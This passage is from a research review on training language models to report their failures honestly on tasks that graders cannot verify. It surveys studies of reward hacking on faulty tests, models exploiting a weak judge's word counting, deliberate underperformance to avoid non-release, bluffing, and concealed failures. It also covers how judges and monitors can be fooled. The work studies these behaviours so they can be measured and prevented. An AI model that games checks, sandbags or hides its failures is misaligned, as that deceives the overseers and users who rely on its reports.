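Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for why the model learned so little from its own mistakes, and neither fit the results. The first was that the model sincerely believed its mistakes, so "admitting" them would not be honest. But training on answers it gave 13% of the time worked no better than training on those it gave 65% of the time. The second was that the model had learned a narrow habit of rejecting its own answers. But both versions of the model rejected other people's wrong answers equally often (89%), and the version whose honesty spread less was more willing to reject its own (47% against 27%).

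A third possible explanation is that honesty training needs lies to correct, and the version trained on its own mistakes had few. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted wrong answers readily when it was not under pressure. Training on supplied mistakes first taught the other version to say things it did not believe, as its 48% error rate shows. This explanation fits both studies, but nobody has tested it directly. The comparison also used a single closed model, largely with one random seed, and the tests of the other two explanations were small.

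Belief did matter in a related test, in which Li and colleagues used expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. Training the model to call that answer false, a correct label that contradicted what it seemed to believe, mostly failed to improve its honesty on the hidden-objective tests. Training it to call the same answer true restored most of the improvement.

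This is a problem for anyone who wants to put hard prompts back into training. A specialist who knows that the kidney recommendation is wrong might reward the model for retracting it, but if the model sincerely believes the recommendation, that reward teaches it to say what the specialist thinks. The grader therefore needs to know what the model believes as well as what is true. Grading mistakes matter too, since reversing a random 10% of the admissions in the original training data weakened the effect.

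### Carrying doubt over to harder questions

The experiments on lying hardly varied difficulty, but some experiments on confidence did. Those experiments trained a model, or a small program attached to it, to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. They tested whether likely failures could be detected, but not whether the model would report them.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, first trained models to predict how consistently they would answer a question, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They then adjusted these predictions using 1,000 graded questions. On question sets not used in training, one small model's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on the 1,000 graded questions alone. The benefit also extended to multiple-choice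 questions, a format absent from the training.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed both topic and difficulty between training and testing. After training only on mathematics, a small model gave more reliable confidence estimates on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, although it got nearly all the answers wrong. This is encouraging for the kidney case because it suggests that a model can learn to recognise its limits in a subject it knows poorly.

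Difficulty caused more trouble in other tests. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) studied a separate program that predicts whether an AI agent will succeed. After training on one set of academic questions, the program did worse on competition mathematics and very hard expert questions than one trained directly on those questions. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction learned on grade-school mathematics consistently improved confidence estimates on a harder version of the same test, while a correction learned on the harder version generally made estimates on the easier one worse. The study recommends matching the difficulty of the training questions to that of the intended use, which a developer who drops hard prompts cannot do.

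None of these tests gave the model an incentive to hide its uncertainty, and the researchers could always score the result against a known answer.

### When every training example is honest

An experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows that error-free grading does not guarantee that a model will be disposed to behave well. The researchers used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating, for instance by treating the faulty test as a special case.

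1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated on 28% of the problems.
2. They kept only honest solutions and inspected the resulting set by hand.
3. They deleted the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions, together with the reasoning that led to them.

On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before the training. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, cheating fell. The likely reason is that the honest solutions came with suspicious reasoning. Half of them mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. When the instruction was removed, nothing in the prompt accounted for this reasoning, so the model probably learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to.

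The same examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before this training. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current commercial models cheat, since developers don't normally generate answers under one instruction and train on them under another. The training set had only 146 examples.

The experiment still exposes a weakness in relying on easy prompts with reliable grades. A model might admit a failure because it predicts that the grader would find it. The grader would rightly reward the admission, but the training would also strengthen the model's tendency to predict what the grader can find.

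### Training on descriptions of good behaviour

If training examples can't demonstrate honesty on every kind of prompt, a developer could try training the model on explanations of honesty instead. Alignment midtraining does this by continuing pretraining on many documents about how an AI should behave, before the model learns to act as an assistant. Developers hope the model will learn general principles and apply them where later training gives no examples. Anthropic's results with documents about Claude's principles were encouraging, but two studies in 2026 found clear limits.

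OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on as many about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an earlier study that had found such training effective. All three were then trained to reason using mathematics, code and questions, without any safety training.

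On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In realistic conversations the difference mostly disappeared, and both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the one that was not. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, including impossible coding tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one collection of documents, all fictional scenarios, and that more or different material might work better.

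Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a situation closer to leaving prompts out. They trained models on documents about an invented shipping business with a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. The models learned those five fully. One model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had not been trained on the documents. In a second model the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller still when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

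A description therefore helped, but far less than a demonstration did. The gain was also easy to reverse. In another test, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice in every fine-tuning example. When the two later conflicted, a model given text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that put profit first, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

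For honesty, the equivalent would be a filter that lets through a few prompts on which a confident bluff earns the reward. If the charter result held for honesty, those few prompts could undo much of the effect of what the model had read about honesty, and asking the model about its values would not reveal the change. But the charter is an invented set of trading rules, whereas models encounter honesty constantly in pretraining and later training, so honesty may be much harder to dislodge. Baines and colleagues also note that their methods may not match those of leading companies.

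### Which distances the experiments covered

The table shows what changed between training and testing in each experiment.

| Experiment | New topic or format | New pressure | Greater difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chaurasia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Yes | No | Not separately |
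| *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | No | Yes, together with topic |
| *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | Yes | No | Yes, together with topic |
| *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Honest solutions to faulty programming tests | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not separately |
| Baines and colleagues | New rules, same task | Yes | No |

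No experiment here kept the topic, pressure and difficulty the same while changing only whether a judge could verify the answer.

Two of the tests included lies that an ordinary overseer would miss. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model that read the transcripts without seeing the secret instructions failed to detect the hidden objective on three of the four tasks. In the Secret Side Constraint setting, someone who cannot read the encrypted instruction cannot tell whether the model is lying about it. Honesty training worked in both tests, which is the best evidence so far that it can improve honesty about things a judge cannot see.

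But the topic and the pressure changed at the same time, and neither team ran a matching version in which the overseer could see the secret. The model may also have inferred from the questions that someone already suspected it. A model that is honest only when a check seems likely might have confessed for that reason.

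## Ways to train honesty on prompts whose answers cannot be graded

A developer who doubts that honesty will carry over to the kidney question can keep the question in training but replace the reward for a correct answer on that prompt with a separate reward for honesty. Nobody can reliably grade the recommendation, but a judge might still be able to tell whether the model reported the step that failed.

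### Splitting the reward in two

For a prompt $x$, let $y$ be the model's answer and $z$ its account of how it got there, which can be part of the answer or a separate text. The reward then has two terms:

$$R = w(x)\, r_{\text{task}}(x,y) + v(x)\, r_{\text{honesty}}(x,y,z)$$

For a mathematics problem with a known solution, both weights can be above zero. For the kidney question, the developer sets $w$ to zero and keeps $v$ above zero. Leaving the prompt out has the same effect as setting both weights to zero.

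The earlier judge, which is 55% accurate and scores confident reviews higher, gives a wrong review 0.65 on average if it is confident and 0.45 if it is openly unsure. Suppose a second judge reads the record of the model's work. It gives 1 to a review that reports the failed step and catches 80% of the reviews that hide it, so a review that hides the step earns 0.2 on average.

| Weights | Hides the failed step | Reports it |
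|---|---|---|
| Task reward only ($w=1$, $v=0$) | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Both rewards ($w=1$, $v=1$) | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Honesty reward only ($w=0$, $v=1$) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With both rewards on, the honest review gets the higher total reward, but only because the second judge is good at catching hidden failures. The first judge's bias gives the dishonest review an advantage of 0.2, and honesty adds $0.8v$, so the weight $v$ must exceed 0.25. If the second judge caught only 10% of hidden failures, $v$ would have to exceed 2. With the task reward off, any positive $v$ is enough.

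With the task reward switched off, nothing on this prompt rewards the model for reading the papers carefully. A model that reads two of them and truthfully reports that it stopped there gets the full honesty reward. Simple work is also easier to describe accurately, so training could push the model toward doing less. A developer can avoid that by letting the honesty reward change only how the model describes its work.

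### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method built this way:

1. The model answers a prompt and earns the usual reward for its answer.
2. A system message then asks it for a confession.
3. The model lists every instruction and objective, stated or implied, that its answer should have met. It assesses whether the answer met each one, and adds any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.
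4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of the uncertainties.
5. That score trains only the confession. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its misbehaviour, then ran it on tests that were unlike the training data and designed to provoke cheating, scheming, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all answers, so if the model misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour.

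*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that fools the judge of its answers might not also fool the judge of its confessions. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an attempt at a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. The trick earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but in an honest confession the model can show exactly how the trick works, and the judge only has to confirm it. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

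OpenAI tested this with a judge that was easy to fool, a weaker model that graded both the answers and the confessions. The prompts set the number of words in each sentence, as in a chef's letter whose sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this, for instance by writing "(12)" after a sentence of some other length. As training went on, the judge missed more violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. The judge has to count the words in only one sentence to accept the confession about the chef's letter, whereas it may have to count every sentence to reject the letter unaided.

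Honesty improved even though the judge was unreliable, which is encouraging. But the model could check sentence length itself, and the judge could confirm a fault once directed to it. Running the same word-count training without the confession reward would show how much of the improvement came from practice at confessing.

Confession training mostly made the admissions more definite. Barak and colleagues found that when a newer version of the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the broken objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether anything had happened. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the model had read that it would not be released if it scored above 50% and gave wrong answers on purpose. It often admitted the wrong answers but left out the reason. For the hospital,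 an account of what happened would be enough, even if the model's reasons stayed unclear.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Unnoticed mistakes are probably more common on tasks that experts find hard, and a reward for honesty cannot make a model confess to them.

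Confessions also report bad behaviour without preventing it. The hospital would still receive four confidently written pages, and would learn about the failed step only if someone requested the confession and passed it on. Confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by storing the persona separately.

Asking a model for a separate report may achieve little if the model isn't trained on that report. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) examined a model that could hide that one of its tool calls was still pending. The prompt asked for a structured record of the work, which the model wrote in the same response as its ordinary report. The record matched the report. It gave the model a place to be honest, but no reward in the experiment depended on how the model filled it in.

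### When a confession reports no fault

Barak and colleagues' argument applies to confessions that admit something. Critics of the method have objected that "nothing is wrong" is as hard to verify as the answer itself. If the model claims that its kidney review met every objective, the judge has to read the sixty papers to check. The judge also has to read them if the confession presents one badly formatted citation as the worst problem.

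The earlier comparison between bluffing and admitting failure also applies to confessions. Let $u$ be the chance that the judge understands and accepts a true admission, and $d$ the chance that it notices a fault the confession leaves out. If an accepted confession earns 1, the model earns a higher average reward by admitting the fault when $u > 1 - d$. For the chef's letter, $u$ might be 0.95 and $d$ 0.5, so the model earns 0.95 on average by admitting the fault and 0.5 by leaving it out. For a kidney review that the judge sees only in its finished form, $u$ might be 0.9 and $d$ 0.02, so the model earns 0.9 by admitting the fault and 0.98 by leaving it out. Over many such prompts, it could learn to confess only what the judge would have found anyway, as the human simulator in the diamond vault would.

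One reply is that a model can rarely predict exactly what a judge will notice. If it cannot distinguish prompts with $d = 0.02$ from those with $d = 0.5$, it has to follow one policy on all of them, and admitting faults may be the better policy on average. This argument applies when the differences between prompts are subtle, but a model can easily distinguish a literature review from a request to count words, so it could follow a different policy on each.

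The developer can also raise $d$ by giving the judge more computing time than the model had or by showing it the record of the model's work. The judge can also require a confession to cover every important judgment call, even when it can't tell which decision was right. For example, it may not be able to reconcile sixty definitions of early kidney disease, but it can tell that the papers use different ones. A confession that leaves out how the model handled those differences is incomplete, regardless of how the model handled them.

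The objection affects where a developer should use confession training. OpenAI reports that the method works even without labels showing whether the model broke an instruction, and suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a consistent false one. Barak and colleagues therefore hope to use it in all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning environments for its products, so that models do not learn to confess only in settings that resemble safety tests. A more cautious developer could train confessions only where the judge has the true answer. The rewards would be more accurate, but the model would again get no direct honesty training on the kidney question. Training confessions everywhere would provide that training, but it risks rewarding false assurances on the prompts where $d$ is lowest.

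As a middle course on prompts without a true answer, the developer could give extra reward for an admission that the judge can verify. Every "nothing is wrong" would earn the same modest reward, because the judge cannot tell the true ones from the false. The result would depend on how large the extra reward is.

### How much a verified admission should earn

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward with this lopsided structure. In one task, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it has a bug. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that it does. If the model answers "correct", no test can prove it right, so it gets the reward without a check. The model can therefore always earn the reward on a buggy function by bluffing that the function is correct.

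Let the unchecked answer pay $b$ and a confirmed bug report pay $r$, and suppose the model's reports succeed with probability $p$. A report earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the code models started with $p = 0.735$, so the reward for a confirmed report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, four variants of logic puzzles, and school mathematics problems where the model could say it did not know. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. Honesty collapsed in runs with ratios well below 1. It recovered in some runs with ratios just below 1, because training made the model's reports succeed more often until they earned more reward than bluffing.

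Those recoveries depended on real checking. In a control, honest verdicts were rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the runs with a checker stayed honest, two were undecided and two collapsed. On the simpler logic puzzles, a classifier that read the model's internal activity could still separate true claims from false ones after the collapse, so the models still encoded which claims were true but had stopped reporting it.

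Paying too much caused a different problem. The table shows how often each code model correctly recognised a program with no bug:

| | Before training | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They got no reward for this, since no input can expose a bug that does not exist. They learned to do it from the buggy programs, because an update that makes the answer "buggy" more likely on one program also makes it more likely on others.

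If confessions work the same way, a developer whose judge accepts 70% of true reports of a failed step has to reward such a report at least 1.4 times as much as "nothing is wrong". If the reward is four times as large, the model may start to confess failures that never happened, and users who get a confession with every answer will soon stop reading them. Some models already confess falsely without any such reward. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models for traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of the traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

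Bottman and Oblomkov also found that a lower reward could work if they started with a high one and reduced it once the model had become better at proving its claims. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that began this way stayed at least 67% honest. Three runs that used the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended no higher than 47%. These results all come from small models on short problems with two possible verdicts, so the exact ratios will not apply to a literature review.

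### What a record can settle

Everything so far depends on whether a judge can verify the model's account, and that varies from one statement to the next. An agent that reviews the kidney studies opens files, runs scripts and receives error messages. If the software keeps a log of these events, a judge can settle some statements without knowing anything about kidneys:

| Statement in the report | What would settle it | Can a judge grade it? |
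|---|---|---|
| "I ran the analysis and it finished without errors" | The script's output | Yes |
| "I opened all sixty papers" | The list of files opened | Yes, though not how carefully the model read them |
| "I could not put the results on one scale" | Failed scripts and abandoned tables | Usually |
| "I dropped four studies after seeing their results" | The order of events in the log | Yes, if the model did this in the open |
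| "I think screening is 60% likely to be worthwhile" | Outcomes for many similar forecasts | Only on average |
| "My argument is sound" | Experts who redo the work, or a long trial | No |
| "There are no other problems" | A complete check of everything | No |

The failed step that would discredit the bluffed review is in the upper half of the table, so a judge can reward the model for mentioning it. Much of the coverage gap is therefore smaller than it first appears, at least for agents whose work leaves a record.

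The record also gives some evidence of what the model knew, which helps a grader avoid penalizing honest mistakes. If the model received an error message before it wrote "finished without errors", the claim is much less likely to be an honest mistake.

Rewards based on a log cover only what the log records. A model could learn to silently drop a doubtful comparison instead of running a script that might fail, and the log would then show no failure. The developer should at least have the software write the log, since a model that writes its own can leave things out. The judge should also read the log before the model's summary, because a persuasive write-up can sway an AI reviewer, as the Redwood Research post found.

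### Shortcuts and flawed tasks

If a log is missing or too long to read, the developer can plant a fault in a known place. For example, it could add a file containing a ready-made recommendation from an unreliable source to the sixty papers, and reward the model for disclosing that it relied on the file. A reader of the finished review might not notice this reliance, but the developer can look for it by comparing the review with the file.

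Training with planted shortcuts covers only the kinds that developers think to plant. Developers also have to build these traps and make them look natural. A model that recognises a trap may learn to be open only about traps, which is one reason Barak and colleagues want to train confessions on ordinary tasks as well.

*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes rewarding models for reporting faults in their training tasks. A model that finds a way to cheat a test could describe it instead of using it, and receive a little more than a passing score, say 110%. As evidence, the model submits two answers that differ by only a few lines and both obviously deserve to fail, but one passes because of the flaw. A panel of judges compares the answers, and a person later confirms the flaw and has the task repaired.

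To guard against models that report everything, the proposal would include some tasks that developers are confident have no flaw, and treat a report on one of them as a warning sign. Other tasks would have a known flaw, and developers would investigate a model that "solves" one. After an occasional mistaken report, the model would just get the same task again without the option to report it. The proposal is untested and could make models better at finding exploits. Bottman and Oblomkov's findings also suggest that developers would need to choose the size of the bonus carefully.

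The two-answer test could also be useful for rubrics. A model could submit two kidney reviews that are identical except that one includes the sentence about the failed step. If the review without that sentence scores higher, the rubric rewards concealment, and the developer can fix that without knowing whether screening is a good idea. But the test can expose only flaws in the grading, so it does not help when the rubric is good and an honest model has made a mistake.

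### Buying the missing grades

A company could also pay specialists to check a sample of the hard prompts properly. If each of 500 questions takes a specialist three days, the work takes 1,500 working days, which a large developer could afford for a sample but not for every prompt. The specialist only has to research each question once. After reading the sixty papers, a kidney doctor can grade eight attempts at the review and note that the papers define early disease differently. A cheap model judge can then check whether each new answer deals with that problem.

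Specialists are most useful when they can work out the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues list ways to improve specialists' judgment: choosing and training them carefully, making the AI point out its important decisions, and using structured methods in which experts deliberate or review each other's work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because human judgment is limited. On the kidney question, two good specialists may still disagree about whether to screen. They are more likely to agree that the model skipped a step, so they may be able to grade its honesty more reliably than its recommendation.

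Some prompts can be graded once later research provides the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, so that experimenters know the result but the model does not. They propose this for studying oversight and generalization, but developers could also use the results to compute rewards. For example, a developer could give the model every kidney paper published before a large trial, ask what the trial will find, and grade the forecast against the published result.

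This approach covers only questions that someone eventually settled. Bowkis and colleagues note that later work corrects errors less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. Even when a result arrives, it can be used to grade only the model's conclusion, not its account of how it reached that conclusion.

### Rewarding stated uncertainty

A late result is better suited to grading how sure the model was. Suppose the model states a probability $q$ that the trial will favour screening. Let $o$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and let the reward be

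$$1 - (q - o)^2$$

If the model believes the probability is $s$ and states $q$, its expected reward is $1 - s(1-q)^2 - (1-s)q^2$. This is highest when $q = s$, meaning the model states the probability it believes.

That holds only if $o$ is the truth. If the developer has no trial result, as with any prompt that nobody can grade, and uses a judge's verdict instead, the model gets the highest reward by predicting that verdict. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are random. A model that is 90% sure screening works should expect a favourable verdict with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, so the reward trains it to say 66% instead of 90%. If the judge is biased, the model learns to state the judge's bias as its own opinion.

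A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has the higher expected reward as long as $\lambda < p/(1-p)$. The mathematics model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained was right 70% of the time, so the limit was about 2.3. With penalties far above that, it almost stopped answering, even on problems it could have solved. This reward also needs a known answer for each prompt, so it can teach a model to say "I don't know" on checkable problems, but the developer has to hope that the model will do the same on prompts that can't be checked.

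### Decomposition and debate

The remaining approach is to try to make hard prompts gradable. In decomposition, the developer splits a task into smaller questions that people can judge, then combines the verdicts. In debate, two AIs argue about an answer, and the judge may need to settle only the one point that decides the dispute. Both methods could in principle reward correctness as well as honesty, which none of the other methods does for unresolved questions.

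Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions work for this sort of task, for two reasons. The first is that some of the smaller questions still need judgment. Anyone can check whether the model copied the right figure from the seventeenth kidney study, but the specialists were already divided over how much weight an observational study deserves against a small trial. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that is true of hard research tasks.

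Their second reason is that the parts are not independent. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. But a literature review weighs evidence, and several studies may share a weakness that can't be seen in any one of them.

Suppose ten studies all favour screening, and each had an 80% chance of doing so if screening works and a 40% chance if it does not. If the studies are independent, the ten results together are about 1,000 times as likely if screening works as if it does not. But if there is also a 20% chance that all ten used a faulty test kit that gives a favourable result whether or not screening works, the results are only 1.4 times as likely. A judge could approve each study individually, and someone who combined the verdicts as if they were independent would still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about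 safety assessments of AI systems, where ten papers might all rest on one theory of how models behave.

Debate may do better on the narrower question of honesty. The developer could give a second model the log of the kidney review and reward it for finding a failure that the first model's account left out. The judge would then have a specific claim to check instead of "nothing is wrong", which raises $d$, the chance of catching an omission. This method requires a second run for each answer and misses any failure that the log does not record. The critic may also miss the same failures as the model it is checking, particularly if they share weights and training data, which Bowkis and colleagues name as a source of correlated errors.

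## How transfer to hard tasks could be tested

A developer might use one of these methods on the kidney question, or leave the question out of training and hope that honesty carries over. Either way, the developer has to find out whether the model is honest on that question. That seems to need a judge who can recognise a dishonest review, but a developer with such a judge could have used them in training.

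Some prompts can be graded reliably, but not in the numbers that training requires. Specialists who take three days to grade each kidney review are too slow for a whole training run, but a few hundred grades can be enough for a test.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to check whether training has carried over to tasks that people judge badly. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict it, or they could get better at evaluating the hard tasks directly.

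A useful theory would predict what share of its failures a model hides on a new class of prompts. It would base the prediction on things a developer can measure, such as which prompts were in training and how much reward admissions of failure received. Researchers could test the predictions on prompts with known answers, but they would then have to trust that the theory also holds for prompts without them. No theory comes close to this yet. The bounds from learning theory allow almost any error rate on the prompts left out of training, and the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether training for oversight carries over to deployment.

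Developers also need better evaluation to choose what to train on. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The developer trains the first model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a similar task that is easier to grade. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the model learns to predict flawed measurements.

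### Stand-ins with known answers

Researchers can study hard-to-check tasks by using ones that the training judge cannot check but someone else can. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe such a design, called sandwiching. It comes from Cotra, one of the three people behind the diamond vault problem:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert.
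2. People without the expertise try to get reliable work out of the model. They can use any method, but no help from experts, including anything experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
4. Only then do experts examine the model's work and judge whether it is good.
5. The researchers revise the method and repeat the process, looking for one that works the first time without experts.

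Cotra's example is close to the hospital's problem. In it, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the questions already had answers, so no experts had to take part. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects, and the other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions and results from four people for each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task, who did better unaided than the model.

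The trial measured correct answers, not honesty, and current models are far stronger than the one it used. But its time limit is an easy way to create a weak judge. A reader with five minutes has to rely on the model's account of a story, but could check that account if given half an hour. For the kidney review, the weak judge could be a doctor who spends five minutes on the four pages, and the expert could be the same doctor with three days and the log of the model's work.

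This stand-in leaves out questions that experts also get wrong, as physicists in 1880 did with the aether, and questions that nobody can check. A model that bluffs only when it expects that no one could ever find out may behave honestly on every task that a specialist can check.

Bowkis and colleagues' other stand-in is research that finished after the model's training data end, which could also supply late grades for training. Older models have earlier cut-off dates, so more finished research can be used to test them. They also suggest giving a model the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project and having it continue the work. Such records could help test honesty in particular. For example, if the original team found that two datasets did not fit together, experimenters could check whether the model's report mentions the same problem.

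A test based on finished research grades only the model's conclusion. It also uses a biased sample, since questions that have been settled are probably easier to check than those still open. Experimenters have to keep the model off the internet, where it could look up the result. If they use an older model to get more questions, they have to guess whether what they learn about its honesty applies to the current one.

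### An experiment that changes only who can check

None of the honesty experiments described earlier changed only whether a judge could verify the answer. Tasks that only experts can check make such an experiment possible:

1. Researchers collect medical data-analysis tasks for which specialists have worked out the answers, and measure how often the model succeeds at each.
2. A weak judge, such as a small language model that sees only the final report, decides whether each report hides a failure. Specialists with the full log decide the same thing. Tasks on which the weak judge nearly always agrees with the specialists form the *gradable* set. Tasks on which it does little better than guessing form the *expert-only* set.
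3. The researchers pair each gradable task with an expert-only one of similar subject and length, on which the model succeeds equally often, say 40% of the time.
4. They make three copies of the model. One gets no honesty training. One trains for honesty only on gradable tasks, with the weak judge's grades. The third trains on the same number of tasks, half of them expert-only, with specialists grading those.
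5. All three copies attempt new tasks from both sets under the same instructions. Specialists count what share of each copy's failures its reports hide.

Matching the tasks by the model's success rate matters because a model might admit failure less readily on tasks it finds hard, no matter who is checking. Without matching, that effect would look as if honesty had not carried over from gradable tasks to ones only experts can check.

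Two other differences could still mislead the researchers. Specialists may grade more accurately than the weak judge, and that alone could make the third copy more honest. To offset this, the researchers can reverse a random 5% of the specialists' grades if the weak judge is wrong on 5% of the gradable tasks. The model may also notice fewer of its failures on expert-only tasks, so the researchers should separately count failures that left a sign in the log, such as an error message the model received.

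The table gives invented results for the share of failures hidden on new expert-only tasks:

| No honesty training | Gradable tasks only | Both sets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 8% | Honesty carried over, which counts against the worry |
| 40% | 36% | 8% | Honesty hardly carried over, which counts for the worry |
| 40% | 36% | 35% | The training barely worked even with expert grades, so the test is inconclusive |
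| 3% | 3% | 3% | The model was already honest, so there was little to correct |

In the first row, training only on gradable tasks achieves 94% of the improvement from training on both sets (30 points out of 32). In the second row, it achieves 12.5%. A real result could well fall in between, and a developer would then have to decide whether the remaining improvement was worth the cost of the specialists. The second row also needs a check on new gradable tasks. If the copy trained only on gradable tasks still hides many failures on the new ones, it never learned to be honest, and the experiment has not tested transfer.

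A large effect would be easy to detect. With 100 failures from each copy, the gap between 36% and 8% is about five times its standard error. A smaller gap, between 13% and 8%, would need about 300 failures per copy to reach two standard errors. At a 40% success rate, each copy would have to attempt about 500 expert-only tasks to produce 300 failures.

The two sets could still differ in a way nobody thought to match. A stricter version would use the same kind of task throughout and change only what the grader sees. During training, the researchers would tell the model in the prompt that the grader reads the log. In the test, they would tell it that the grader reads only the final report, then compare the report with the log afterwards. This would isolate the effect of an expected check, but it would also draw the model's attention to the check, which ordinary prompts seldom do.

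A clear finding that honesty transfers would apply only to tasks that experts can check. It would still make transfer to the remaining tasks more plausible, especially if honesty did not decline as the weak judge got worse. A clear finding that honesty does not transfer would be harder to dismiss, because if a model hides failures that a specialist could find in three days, there is little reason to expect it to report failures that nobody could find.

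### What 300 clean audits prove

A company can also test its own model without a controlled experiment, by drawing answers at random from real use and paying specialists to check them thoroughly. Suppose specialists audit $n$ answers and find no dishonesty. If the true rate of dishonest answers is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

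$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. With 300 clean audits the bound is 0.99%, so the company can be fairly confident that fewer than about one answer in a hundred is dishonest. At three days each, those audits take 900 working days. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits and 9,000 working days. If the specialists find one dishonest answer among 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

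The bound covers only the population from which the company drew its sample. If a tenth of all prompts are hard to check, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 of them, and a clean result puts the upper bound for hard prompts at only about 10%. A company worried about hard prompts should sample them separately. It also needs 300 different prompts, because 300 answers to the same ten questions are not independent. Many of the audited answers may also contain no failure to hide. If the model failed on 60 of the 300, the bound on the share of failures it hides is about 5%.

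Auditors also have to recognise dishonesty when they see it. If they catch a share $s$ of the dishonest answers, the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With $s = 0.8$, 300 clean audits put an upper bound of about 1.25% on the rate. With $s = 0.1$, the bound is about 10%. With $s = 0$, there is no bound, however many answers the auditors read. The company can estimate $s$ by removing the sentence about a failed step from some reviews, secretly adding those reviews to the audit, and counting how many the auditors catch. But a model that learned to satisfy reviewers may hide its failures better than the person who prepared those reviews, so the estimate may be too high.

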